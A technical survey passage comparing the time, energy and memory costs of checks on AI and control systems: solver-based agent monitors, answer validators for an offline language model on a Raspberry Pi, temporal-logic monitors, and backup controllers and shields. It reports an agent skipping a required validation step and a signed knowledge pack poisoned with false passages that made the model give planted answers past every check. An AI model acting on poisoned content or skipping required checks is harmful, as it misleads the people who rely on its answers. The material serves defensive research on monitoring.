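A logic solver takes more time and energy than a rule lookup but less than a judge. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one in *VIGIL* to check whether agents follow the written instructions that come with their tools. In their main example, an agent processing video for a self-driving car estimates the camera's motion and uses that estimate to find moving objects. The instructions require the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent skips this step. Each action looks normal, and the final output passes its format checks.

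VIGIL turns the record of the run into a set of logical facts and each rule into a logical condition. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether the facts and the condition can both be true. If they cannot, the run has broken the rule, and the solver's output identifies the step responsible. On a server with a 16-thread Xeon processor, the check took 0.27 seconds per run on average, and building the facts took another 0.06 seconds.

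The whole process took 4.38 seconds, of which a language model spent 4.05 seconds translating the instructions into formal rules. Li and colleagues point out that a deployment could store and reuse the translated rules, which by their figures would cut the time to about a third of a second. Someone could also read the stored rules before they are used. In one false alarm, VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single event because the model had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes.

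A third of a second is still slow for what the rule requires. The clinic could enforce "validate before use" by storing one flag for each estimate, which the monitor sets at validation and the gate reads before use. Looking up a flag takes about as long as checking any other predicate. The solver makes more sense for an organisation with hundreds of changing rules and nobody to write a monitor for each. For a dozen stable rules, using the solver before deployment and a simple program afterwards is better.

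| What the check computes | Source | Average time | Time covers | Conditions |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Lookup in a policy file | Aravind | 0.2 ms | one action | Mac |
| Pattern search for secrets | Sidik and colleagues | 0.24 ms | one call | stand-in for the language model |
| Decision trees and list of known values | Sequeira and colleagues | under 10 ms | a whole run | replay of recorded runs |
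| Solver's verdict | Li and colleagues | 270 ms | a whole run | Xeon server |
| LLM judge | Sequeira and colleagues | 1,200 ms | one judged action | two 96 GB graphics cards |

These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different machines, and some cover a single action while others cover a whole run. A solver that runs again before every action would also use more time than one that checks the run once. The difference between 0.2 for a policy lookup and 0.24 for a pattern search is therefore not enough to conclude that the lookup is faster. The large gaps are more reliable. The solver and the judge ran on powerful hardware and were still about a thousand times slower than the simple checks, so moving everything to one cheap machine would probably widen the gap.

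Studies would need to report overhead more fully to allow better comparisons. Dantas and colleagues looked for the overhead of six systems that check running agents, and five gave no usable figure. The sixth, AgentSpec, reported milliseconds per rule. None of the 38 studies in their review measured how much longer a complete task takes with the checks on.

### A language model on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, avoid the problem of mixed machines by running a language model and its checks on the same small single-board computer, a Raspberry Pi 5 with four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. They cut off its network access so that everything had to run locally. Both work for a company that develops software in this area, but the models they tested are publicly available and they have released their code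 and data.

The assistant answers questions from a library of 950 passages taken from 28 Wikipedia articles. It finds the passages most similar to the question and gives them to the model, with instructions to answer only from those passages and cite one by number, or otherwise reply that the question is unanswerable. The test had 300 questions. The library contained an answer to 100 of them. Another 100 were on topics the library covers but were written so that the relevant passage doesn't answer them. The last 100 were about articles not in the library.

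Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, compressed to about four bits per parameter. They tested each model with three passages per question, and also tested the 3-billion-parameter model with one and with five.

| Model | Passages | Median time | Energy per question | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion | 3 | 10 s | 77 J | 27% |
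| 3 billion | 1 | 8 s | 62 J | 45% |
| 3 billion | 3 | 22 s | 174 J | 75% |
| 3 billion | 5 | 36 s | 286 J | 52% |
| 7 billion | 3 | 50 s | 399 J | 75% |

The board drew between 7.6 and 8.0 watts in every configuration, so the energy used depended almost entirely on the time taken. The power figures are estimates from the board's own sensors and include its idle power.

With three or more passages, processing the prompt took 89 to 95 per cent of the model's time, and writing the answer took the rest. The length of the prompt therefore affects the total time more than the length of the reply does. Adding passages didn't always improve accuracy. With five passages instead of three, the middle model took 14 seconds longer and answered fewer questions correctly, perhaps because the extra passages interfered with its answers.

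The two larger models differ more than the table suggests, because it counts an answer as correct if it contains the right words anywhere. Under a stricter measure that penalises surplus words, the largest model scored 74 per cent and the middle one 31. The largest typically answered in two tokens and the middle one in twelve. Shorter answers would help a gate that has to find a dose in the reply, but there are faster ways to get them than using a model that takes twice as long.

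### What each check on the answers achieved

The check that uses the least time and energy in the study is an output validator, a fixed program that treats any reply with a citation but no answer as a refusal. Of the smallest model's replies to the 300 questions, 90 were of this kind, 27 were correct answers, 23 were wrong answers and 160 were explicit refusals.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis define risk as the share of answered questions that the model did not answer correctly. Without the validator, an empty reply counts as an answer. The validator therefore cut the risk from 0.81 to 0.46:

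$$\frac{23+90}{27+23+90}=\frac{113}{140}\approx 0.81 \qquad\qquad \frac{23}{27+23}=\frac{23}{50}=0.46$$

The improvement is large, but the 23 wrong answers remain because the validator only reclassified replies that contained no claim. This is still useful, since a health worker can act on "no answer found" more easily than on a stray citation, and the validator lost no correct answers in the test. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the time it takes negligible. For the largest model, which produced 13 empty replies, the validator lowered the risk from 0.36 to 0.29.

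A second check compares the question with the best passage found and refuses to answer if they are too dissimilar. This adds almost no computation, because the search, which takes about 0.7 seconds, has already computed the similarity. The threshold was set so that about 90 per cent of answerable questions would pass. In tests on questions not used to set the threshold, the check stopped 88 per cent of questions about the missing articles but only 28 per cent of the trick questions. A trick question about a topic in the library resembles the passages just as a genuine one does. The threshold also removed between 2 and 8 percentage points of correct answers.

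The slowest check was a separate, smaller neural network that estimates whether the passages support the answer. It took 2.1 to 2.4 seconds per answer with three passages and helped little, scoring between 0.50 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. Part of the problem was a crude program that turned each question and answer into a sentence for the network to assess, so a better program might improve the results.

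A simple text search would not have caught these errors either. In 22 of the 23 cases where the largest model wrongly answered a trick question, it had copied a phrase word for word from the passages that did not answer the question. In a clinic, this would be like quoting a real line from the dosing guideline that applies to a different drug.

### Signed updates and a poisoned one

An offline device also has to receive new guidance, perhaps on a memory stick. In the Raspberry Pi study, updates arrive as knowledge packs, which contain the passages and the index needed to search them. The publisher signs each pack digitally, and the device uses the signature to check who made the pack and whether anyone has altered it.

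Checking a pack took about 4.5 milliseconds. Computing the search data for the 950 passages on the device took 28.8 minutes, roughly 400,000 times as long. It therefore makes sense for a ministry or charity to prepare the pack centrally and for each clinic to check only the signature.

An outdated pack still has a valid signature, so if only the signature were checked, someone could reinstall last year's guidance with a dose limit that the publisher has since lowered. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested nine kinds of bad pack. A check of the signature and file contents accepted six of them, including outdated packs and packs signed with a key that the publisher had withdrawn. A fuller check, which also covered the version number, expiry date, key status and compatibility with the search software, rejected all nine and took almost no longer.

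Their first version of the fuller check had a bug. It accepted a signature from any key the device trusted, but checked only whether the publisher had withdrawn the key named in the pack. An attacker could therefore sign a pack with a withdrawn key, name the current key in it, and pass the check. The authors found and fixed this during review. The expiry check relies on the device's clock, as does the clinic's 24-hour dose limit.

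The last test used a pack with false content and a valid signature. It covered 30 questions that the middle model had answered correctly. For each question, five short passages asserting a wrong answer were written. All 150 were added to the library, and the result was signed with the publisher's real key. The pack passed every check. The model answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, refused to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one.

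The checks on the answers were almost as ineffective. The false passages looked highly relevant because they repeated the wording of the questions, and they supported the false answers. Of the 14 planted answers, 13 passed the similarity threshold, the text search and the neural network.

In this case, an independent dose gate would offer some protection. If its limits come from a separate, reviewed table, the gate will still block a dose of 240 mg for a 12 kg child when a false passage leads the model to propose it. But it will allow 120 mg when the child needs 180 mg, because both doses are within the limits. If the same pack supplies the dose table, an attacker or a careless editor can change the limits as well. Someone has to check the pack's contents before the publisher signs them, which takes hours of expert time.

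The study covered one device, one family of models and one set of English questions, and its 150 false passages made up a large share of the library, so the exact rates could be quite different for a clinical guideline. The timings should transfer better, at least to other small computers with similar processors.

### Forcing a proposal into a fixed form

A gate needs separate fields for drug and dose, but a language model normally produces sentences. Constrained generation solves this by limiting what the model can write. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and the software picks the next token according to these scores. A constraint program tracks the position in a formal grammar and removes every token that the grammar does not allow there. If the grammar requires a drug code from a list of six, followed by a whole number of milligrams,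 the model cannot write "the usual amount".

The program first converts the grammar into lookup tables, which it can store and reuse. It then finds the permitted tokens at every step. On the Raspberry Pi, the 3-billion-parameter model writes 5.6 tokens a second, or one every 179 milliseconds. If finding the permitted tokens took one millisecond, an assumed figure, it would slow the writing by less than 1 per cent. On a fast server that produces a token every few milliseconds, the same work would take up a much larger share of the time. Published figures are scarce here too. Dantas and colleagues list one agent system that enforces rules by constraining generation, Agent-C, and it is among the five with no stated overhead.

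Constraining the output can save time because the program can insert fixed text, such as field names, instead of having the model write it. The model still has to read the inserted text, but on the Raspberry Pi it reads about five times as fast as it writes. A short fixed form also prevents long, unrequested explanations.

The grammar guarantees only the form of the proposal. It accepts both "240 mg" and "180 mg", so the gate is still necessary. A developer could build a new grammar for each child that lists only the permitted doses, and the gate would then never have to block a dose outside the single-dose range. But, as with silently trimming a dose, the worker would not see that the model would otherwise have proposed 240 mg.

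The grammar must also let the model decline to answer. The smallest model in the Raspberry Pi study left out the answer in 30 per cent of its replies. A grammar that required an answer would have forced the model to give one each time, and many of those added answers would presumably have been wrong.

### A budget for one consultation

If the clinic runs its assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, with the 3-billion-parameter model and three passages from the dosing guideline, a suggestion takes 22 seconds and 174 joules, based on the measured medians. The table shows the time and energy that different checks would add at 8 watts. The times for the dose rules (a generous 1 millisecond) and for saving the running total (20 milliseconds) are assumptions. The figure for the neural network comes from the study. The last row assumes that the same model acts as judge and reads a prompt of the same length.

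| Checks | Added time | Added energy | Checks' share of total time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dose rules | 0.001 s | 0.008 J | 0.005% |
| Dose rules, with the total saved to a memory card | 0.021 s | 0.17 J | 0.1% |
| The same, plus a neural network that checks the answer against the passages | 2.4 s | 19 J | 10% |
| Dose rules and saved total, plus the language model as judge | 22 s | 174 J | 50% |

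After waiting 22 seconds, the worker would not notice the time the first two options add. The judge doubles the wait, so the clinic would have to decide whether a second opinion from the same small model is worth another 22 seconds. Consulting the judge only in ambiguous cases, as Agent-Sentry does, would shorten the average wait. If one suggestion in ten needed the judge, it would add about 2.2 seconds on average.

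At 40 suggestions a day, the model uses about 7,000 joules, or 1.9 watt-hours, roughly a tenth of a smartphone battery. The dose rules and the saved totals together use about 7 joules a day. The board uses much more just by being on. If it draws 3 watts while idle, it uses 24 watt-hours in an eight-hour day, so a clinic on solar power would save far more energy by switching the board off between patients than by leaving out the checks.

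The checks take up a much larger share of the time if the dosing model is not a language model. A small statistical model that works from age, weight and a few symptoms might take 5 milliseconds. The whole decision would then take 26 milliseconds, most of it spent saving the running total, and the checks' share would rise from 0.1 to about 80 per cent. The worker would still get an answer almost at once. For budgeting, the added seconds and joules are more useful than the percentage.

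If an unnecessary escalation takes five minutes of a clinician's time, it takes as long as running the dose rules 300,000 times at a millisecond each. A slower rule check, such as one that interprets a record properly instead of comparing its first few characters, is therefore worth using if it prevents even a few false blocks.

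## Monitors that fit on a microcontroller

A water utility might let a learned model decide when its pumps run. The model can run on an office computer, but the last check before a pump starts may have to fit on a microcontroller with 32 kilobytes of memory. Suppose one rule is "the pump may run only if the pressure has stayed normal since the last successful self-test". That test may have been months ago, and the chip can't store months of readings, but a monitor can reduce the history needed for this rule to a single bit.

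### How a rule over time becomes one line of code

Temporal logic adds operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Past-time temporal logic has only operators that refer to the past. "Previously *p*" means that *p* held one step ago, and "once *p*" means that it held at some step so far. "*p* since *q*" means that *q* held at some step and *p* has held at every step after it. A rule built from these operators is either true or false at each step, so the monitor can always evaluate it immediately.

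Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, gave a method for turning any such rule into a small program. It works because the value of each operator depends only on the current step and the step before. If *S*(*t*) is the value of "*p* since *q*" at step *t*, then

$$S(t) = q(t)\ \text{or}\ \bigl(p(t)\ \text{and}\ S(t-1)\bigr)$$

with *S*(0) false. For the pump, *p* is "the pressure is normal" and *q* is "a self-test has just succeeded".

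| Step | Self-test succeeds (*q*) | Pressure normal (*p*) | *S* one step earlier | *S* now |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | false | false |
| 2 | yes | yes | false | true |
| 3 | no | yes | true | true |
| 4 | no | no | true | false |
| 5 | no | yes | false | false |
| 6 | yes | no | false | true |

At step 5 the pressure is normal again, but the pump has to stay off until the next successful self-test. Step 6 may be surprising. The "since" operator requires *p* only after the step at which *q* held, so a self-test that succeeds during a pressure fault lets the pump run. An engineer who doesn't want this can write "*p* since (*p* and *q*)" instead. In C, the original version is the single line `S = q || (p && S);`, and each update takes the same time however long the monitor has been running.

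Longer rules work the same way. One example is "whenever the pump starts, an operator has unlocked it, and since then the controller has not lost both its pressure sensors". Havelund and Roşu work through a rule of this shape. It has nine parts, counting the whole rule, each condition and each combination of conditions. Their program evaluates the smallest parts first and stores each part's value for the current and previous steps, which takes 18 bits. They note that the next step uses only three of the old values, one for each temporal operator, so three bits of history are enough. Evaluating the conditions usually takes longest, and on a pump controller, reading a pressure sensor may well take longer than all the logic that follows.

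### Rules that need more memory

Some rules concern the future, so a monitor has to wait before checking them. Suppose treated water takes an hour to reach a downstream sensor, and the rule is "one hour after every chlorine dose, the chlorine level is within limits". The monitor can't check a noon dose until one o'clock. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a monitoring library that converts a rule about a limited period in the future into a past-time rule, which it evaluates at the end of that period. The chlorine rule becomes "if there was a dose exactly an hour ago, the level is within limits now".

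The monitor therefore has to keep track of whether there was a dose in each second of the past hour. That takes 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes, for one yes-or-no signal. If a dose is possible at any second, no program can use fewer bits, because two different hours of dosing would then leave the monitor in the same state. Those hours differ in at least one second, and an hour after that second the monitor would be unable to treat them differently, as it must. If the controller never doses more than four times an hour, the monitor can instead store up to four dose times of 12 bits each.

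Other rules with a one-hour window need much less memory, or much more:

| Rule, checked once a second | What the monitor stores | Memory |
|---|---|---:|
| Pressure has stayed normal since the last successful self-test | one truth value | 1 bit |
| Someone acknowledges every alarm within an hour | the age of the oldest unacknowledged alarm | 12 bits |
| The chlorine level is within limits one hour after each dose | whether there was a dose in each second | 450 bytes |
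| The average pressure over the past hour stays below a limit | 3,600 readings of 16 bits | 7,200 bytes |

Memory use depends on the sampling rate as much as on the window. At 100 samples a second, the chlorine rule would need 45,000 bytes, more than the whole chip has. For the average, the engineer can store 60 one-minute totals in 240 bytes, if the window may move forward a minute at a time.

Rules about many patients or devices need a table with a row for each. *Hierarchical Security Monitoring for Edge-IoT* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) splits such a rule between small devices and a gateway, a computer that collects their messages. Each device checks its own traffic for oversized messages, empty messages, timestamps that jump backwards and messages less than half a second apart. Every five seconds it sends the gateway one of four verdicts, from "satisfied" to "violated". The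 gateway looks for coordinated attacks by checking whether at least three devices have each produced suspicious verdicts within the past minute. No single device could detect such an attack, and sending every message to the gateway would use far more bandwidth.

The gateway's table needs only 2,400 bytes to store the times of the last three suspicious verdicts for each of 200 devices, at four bytes per time. But it grows with the number of devices, and an attacker who can invent device names can fill it, so the programmer has to set a maximum size and decide what happens when the table is full. Kekatos and colleagues measured less than a microsecond per message on the devices, but they simulated those devices on a fast Apple desktop processor. Processing a message would take longer on a Raspberry Pi, and even longer on a microcontroller.

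### Copilot and proofs about generated code

An engineer can write the one-line monitor by hand, but dozens of rules are safer to write in a specialised language from which a program generates the code. NASA has funded one such tool, Copilot, since 2008. Its language represents every signal as a stream, an endless sequence with one value per time step.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, illustrate Copilot with a thermostat that averages five temperature readings and switches the heating on below 18°C and off above 21°C. Copilot first rejects any rule that depends on future values or on an unlimited history. It then generates C code in which each stored stream is a ring buffer, a fixed-length array in which each new value overwrites the oldest. The thermostat's buffer takes 20 bytes. The generated code contains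 no loops or recursion, so every step finishes after a limited number of operations.

The code generator can have bugs, so Scott and colleagues built a second tool, CopilotVerifier, which proves that the C code for a particular monitor matches its specification. The proof uses induction to show that the specification and the C program start in corresponding states, and that whenever their states correspond before a step, they raise the same alarms during the step and end it in corresponding states. An SMT solver checks these conditions. The solver took less than a second to prove the main condition for a rule about drones flying too close to other aircraft.

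Developing the verifier revealed several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of zero. The developers have since fixed them. The project took just under a year, which is quick for compiler verification but far beyond a clinic's means. The tool is free, however, and usually needs no input beyond the monitor itself.

The proof relies on the C compiler Clang being correct, and it covers code compiled without optimisation, although users may switch optimisation on for the final product. It also shows only that the C program performs the same decimal arithmetic in the same order as the specification, so it will not catch a rounding error that affects both.

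Copilot monitors have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous changes such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes a chain of tools that lets engineers there write requirements in restricted English instead of Copilot's language. The tools translate the requirements into past-time temporal logic and produce Copilot monitors in C. These tools may be the most useful part for a small utility without a formal-methods specialist, though somebody still has to check that the English means what the engineers intended.

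### R2U2, RTLola and RTAMT

R2U2, developed mainly at Iowa State University, checks rules about the past and about limited windows of the future, such as "the valve opens within 20 steps". It is available as C, C++ and Rust software and as a circuit for an FPGA, a chip whose wiring the developer can configure. In the C version, the developer allocates all memory before the program runs. When R2U2 finishes evaluating parts of a rule at different times, it stores the earlier results in queues, so longer windows need more memory. An online calculator estimates the memory and time each rule needs.

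Even so, R2U2 was too large for the spare space on a chip in the knee of NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut2, and its developers had to redesign its main algorithms. They also report that a Japanese satellite mission required a provable memory limit of 200 KB, over six times the memory of the pump chip. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier present a Rust version with lower overhead.

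In *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System* (2021), Hertz, Luppen and Rozier ran the R2U2 monitor on recorded data from a research rocket's accident and concluded that the monitor would have prevented it. Replaying real data is a better test than inventing an example. But engineers who know how a flight failed can write rules to fit that failure, so the result is weak evidence of how many unforeseen failures the monitor would catch.

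RTLola, from Saarland University, uses streams, as Copilot does, but has built-in support for averages, counts and sums over windows of real time. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) compiled three sets of rules into FPGA circuits for an unmanned helicopter of the German Aerospace Center. One set checked whether the helicopter had left its permitted area, one checked the GPS data, and one compared GPS with the motion sensors.

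None of the three sets needed more than 600 bytes of memory. The circuits used about 0.15 watts when idle and about 2 watts at peak, which would be a noticeable drain on a battery. Logic was the scarcer resource. The paper reports that the three sets used 71, 67 and 46 per cent of the FPGA's logic when compiled separately, so they might not fit on it together unless they could share circuits. Baumeister and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying logs from earlier flights. It detected all 12 crossings of the boundary but had not yet flown.

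The Crazyflie, a miniature drone, is a more useful example for a pump engineer than a larger aircraft. *Tiny Drone, Tiny Resources* (2025) describes RTLola monitors that run on the same microcontroller as the drone's flight software. According to the paper, the chip has 92 kilobytes of memory for data and one megabyte for programs. Sharing the chip avoids buying an FPGA, but it leaves less processing time and memory for both the monitor and the flight software.

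RTAMT answers a different question: by how much does a signal satisfy or break a rule? Yamaguchi and colleagues call this number robustness. In their example, a signal must stay at or below 1.1. One run satisfies the rule with a robustness of 0.048, which is its smallest distance from the limit, and another breaks it with −0.198. The recurrence for "since" needs only a small change. If *P*(*t*) and *Q*(*t*) are the robustness of the two conditions, then

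$$R(t) = \max\bigl(Q(t),\ \min(P(t),\ R(t-1))\bigr)$$

starting from minus infinity. The monitor now stores one number where it previously stored one bit, and a utility could use a shrinking margin as an early warning.

These margins are easy to misread. A rule about pressure and temperature compares bars with degrees unless the engineer rescales them. A rule can also have a comfortable margin only because nothing triggered it. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, every request must receive a response within five steps. A run without any requests has a robustness of 1, which measures only how far the request signal was from counting as a request. RTAMT can distinguish such a margin from one that reflects the responses if the engineer marks which signals are inputs and which are outputs. RTAMT is a Python library that connects to the robotics framework ROS and the engineering software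 Simulink, so it suits a laptop or a robot's main computer better than the pump chip.

### Deadlines and the longest possible delay

A pump controller has to finish its work on time at every step. Suppose it runs 100 times a second and its control program takes 7 of the 10 milliseconds available. A monitor that adds only 0.2 milliseconds on average can still make it miss deadlines. If the monitor takes 5 milliseconds once in every 100,000 steps, its average hardly changes, but the controller misses a deadline about every 17 minutes.

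Engineers therefore look for the worst-case execution time, the longest that a piece of code can take on a given processor for any permitted input. A static analysis finds it by adding up the time each instruction can take along every path through the program and choosing the largest total. Measurement alone can't establish it, because the slowest case may never occur in the tests. The analysis is feasible for Copilot's loop-free code on a simple microcontroller. On a tablet, the time for an instruction depends on what the processor's fast memory contains and what other programs are doing, so a safe limit is harder to calculate and often much higher than the usual time. Python's automatic memory management also adds pauses that are hard to predict.

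Havelund and Roşu suggest evaluating a condition only when it can still affect the verdict. If one condition already makes an "or" true, the program skips the other. This reduces the average time, but the worst case may stay the same because the program must still evaluate every condition on some inputs. For a hard deadline, a monitor that always takes 0.3 milliseconds is better than one that usually takes 0.1 but occasionally 4.

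The NASA team at Langley used randomised tests and measuring tools as evidence that its Copilot monitors used limited time and memory. The monitors' lack of loops supports the claim that a limit exists, but tests can only show the longest running time observed.

A monitor can also disturb the system by using memory the controller needs, or by delaying messages when it requests extra data. Copilot's proof assumes that the functions that respond to an alarm don't change the monitor's memory, which their programmer has to ensure. The helicopter's FPGA avoided most such problems because it shared no processor time or memory with the flight software. It received its data from the flight logger, which had spare capacity. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes another R2U2 installation that only read the messages already passing between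 components.

A monitor that only raises alarms can finish slightly late, but the pump's gate has to run within the 10-millisecond step, so its worst-case running time counts towards the deadline.

### Missing and faulty readings

The recurrence for "since" works only if every reading arrives and is correct. Suppose the pressure reading at step 3 of the earlier trace is missing. *S* was true at step 2, so at step 3 it is true if the pressure was normal and false otherwise. The monitor should record *S* as "unknown", which takes two bits instead of one. At step 4 the pressure is abnormal, so *S* becomes false whatever happened at step 3. If the pressure had been normal at step 4, *S* would have stayed unknown until the next self-test. While *S* is unknown, the gate should keep the pump off or ask an operator.

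*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same principle for whole systems. A component whose observations are missing or too uncertain should explicitly report an unknown or degraded status. Many controllers instead reuse the last reading, so a dead sensor looks like a working one with a steady reading.

Extra rules can detect some of these faults. Baumeister and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm if fewer than ten GPS updates arrive in three seconds, and another if the receiver reports fewer than nine satellites more than 12 times in five seconds. They needed such rules because GPS can produce plausible numbers that are badly wrong. When they pushed the helicopter by hand across an enclosed yard, the reported speed was off by up to 1.5 metres a second, mainly because the walls reflected the signals. Replaying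 this data produced 113 alarms about the GPS alone and 36 about disagreements with the motion sensors. Many of these alarms had the same cause, so an operator would need them grouped.

Comparing two sensors helps only if the comparison allows for their normal errors. A simplified rule in the paper calculates position from acceleration and raises an alarm if it differs from the GPS position by more than 0.5 metres. A constant error of just 0.01 metres per second squared in the acceleration produces a position error of

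$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 10^2 = 0.5 \text{ metres}$$

after ten seconds, and the error keeps growing. The full version of the rule compares changes in speed averaged over ten seconds, which prevents this build-up.

A monitor can also miss faults that occur between readings. If it samples once a second, it can miss a pressure surge lasting 0.3 seconds, even if every reading is accurate. Restarts can cause missed events too, because Havelund and Roşu's method treats the first step as if the system had always been in that state. If the controller restarts while the pump is running, the monitor doesn't register a pump start, so it never applies a "whenever the pump starts" rule to check whether an operator unlocked the pump. The engineer can prevent this by having the controller switch the pump off at every restart.

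### Rules that no monitor can decide

Some rules stay "inconclusive" forever, however much memory the monitor has. Under the rule "after every alarm, someone eventually inspects the pump", the monitor can never report a violation, because a late inspection may still come. It can never report that the rule is satisfied either, because another alarm may follow. As with the payment confirmations, a deadline would let the monitor report a violation.

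Very few rules allow a monitor to reach a definite verdict on every possible run. One example is "if the first command is a self-test, the second is a pressure reading", for which the monitor can stop after two commands. *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) shows that, in the logic it studies, monitors for such rules never need to repeat a state. For most safety rules, such as "the pressure never exceeds 6 bar", the only definite verdict a monitor can reach is "false".

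Safety properties don't always have small, fast monitors either. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Roşu, 2012) shows that monitoring a safety property can be arbitrarily hard, and that there are as many safety properties as real numbers. There are far fewer possible programs, since each is a finite text, so most safety properties have no monitor at all. Nobody could write those properties down, so the practical concern is rules that people can write but that take a lot of time or memory to check.

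Precise timing makes it harder to recognise such rules in advance. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) notes that for several expressive languages with time limits, no algorithm can determine for every rule whether it can be satisfied. The paper therefore generates monitors from the form of the rule, a method that may miss a complete monitor even when one exists. Tools for small devices are stricter. Schwenger's doctoral thesis on RTLola describes an analysis that finds inconsistencies in the rules and predicts the monitor's resource use before anyone installs it. If the monitor would need more memory than the chip has, the engineer can shorten a window or sample less often.

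## Backup controllers and safety tables computed in advance

Keeping the pump off is a safe response to a missing pressure reading only while the tank it feeds still has water. If the learned model or its sensors fail for longer than that, a backup controller has to run the pump. The backup can be crude and inefficient, as long as engineers can prove that it keeps the water level within limits.

### When the backup takes over

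Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that isn't fully verified, a simple verified backup, and a verified decision module that switches between them. In one system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The trusted base includes the backup, the decision module and the equations that describe how the aircraft moves, but not the high-performance controller.

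The decision module has to switch early enough for the backup to work. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of safe states that the system never leaves once the backup is in control. Because physical systems have inertia, some states are still safe but no longer recoverable.

Suppose a learned model controls a valve that fills a 1,000-litre tank at up to 20 litres a second. To prevent an overflow, the backup closes the valve, which takes 10 seconds. If the flow falls evenly during that time, up to 100 litres still enter, so the backup can only be sure of preventing an overflow from 900 litres or less. If the decision module checks the level every Δ seconds, the learned model can add another 20Δ litres before the next check. At a level of *L* litres, it may therefore stay in control only if

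$$L + 20\Delta + 100 \le 1000$$

The backup takes over above 880 litres if checks run every second and above 800 litres if they run every five seconds, so less frequent checks leave more of the tank unused. The general method is to shrink the recoverable set by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

This rule doesn't take the model's proposed action into account, so at 890 litres the backup takes over even if the model is about to close the valve. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a less restrictive test. The decision module predicts the state one step ahead under the proposed action, and switches to the backup only if that state is not recoverable. In this design, the backup must also stay in control for a minimum time, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller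 is stable alone.

### A robot that left its path

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex controller on a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The backup is a simple rule that steers towards a point further along the path. Before deployment, software divided the possible combinations of sideways and heading error into cells. It then looked for cells from which it could prove that the backup would bring the robot back without straying more than 1 metre from the path, and repeated this for different ranges of path curvature. The proof took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup.

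On the robot, the decision module only looks up the cells for the bends ahead. Over 81,749 decisions, this took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, and the controller had 50 milliseconds per step. The robot's processor was an Intel i7, so a microcontroller would take much longer. The 4.13 milliseconds is only the slowest time observed, and Jäger and colleagues say the gap between it and the average needs further analysis.

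They first tested the controller in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. In 4,000 runs they reversed the steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 1 metre, even though the module predicted only one step ahead. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay.

Predicting 15 steps ahead, or 0.75 seconds, kept the real robot within 0.69 metres of the path in every test. Ten steps were not enough in two of the nine combinations of backup controller and curvature. The number of steps needed was therefore found by trial, and the proof covers only a simplified model of the robot. With a 12-step prediction, the system also supervised a neural network that imitated a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the backup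 took over about once per run, excluding the start and end of the track.

Jäger and colleagues also combined two backups, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that usually finishes sooner. The learned controller may continue as long as either could recover the robot. In simulation, the faulty controller drifted an average of 0.44 metres from the path before a backup took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with either backup alone.

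### Solving a game before deployment

A shield stores which actions are safe in each state and lets the learned model choose among them, so it needs no separate backup controller. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea with traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The traffic light controller may respond to traffic sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, which can make it too complex to verify. The shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have a green light at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without an interval when both are red.

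A shield that always showed everyone red would satisfy all three rules, so Bloem and colleagues also require it to change the lights only when it has to, and as little as possible. Unlike Schneider's monitors, the shield cannot stop the program, because the lights must always show something.

To compute a shield, software treats safety as a game. The system chooses an action, and its environment then chooses the worst result that a model of the environment allows. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The software starts with the set *W*₀ of all states that are not yet unsafe and repeatedly removes those with no safe way forward:

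$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible results in } W_i \,\}$$

With finitely many states, this must stop. For each state that remains, the shield stores every action whose possible results all remain too.

In this example, a robot drives straight towards a wall. Each second it can lower its speed by 1 metre per second, keep it, or raise it by 1, up to a maximum of 3. It then travels for one second at the new speed, and crashes if the wall is nearer than the distance it would cover. The table shows which speeds the shield allows next.

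| Current speed | 0 m to the wall | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2 | removed in round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
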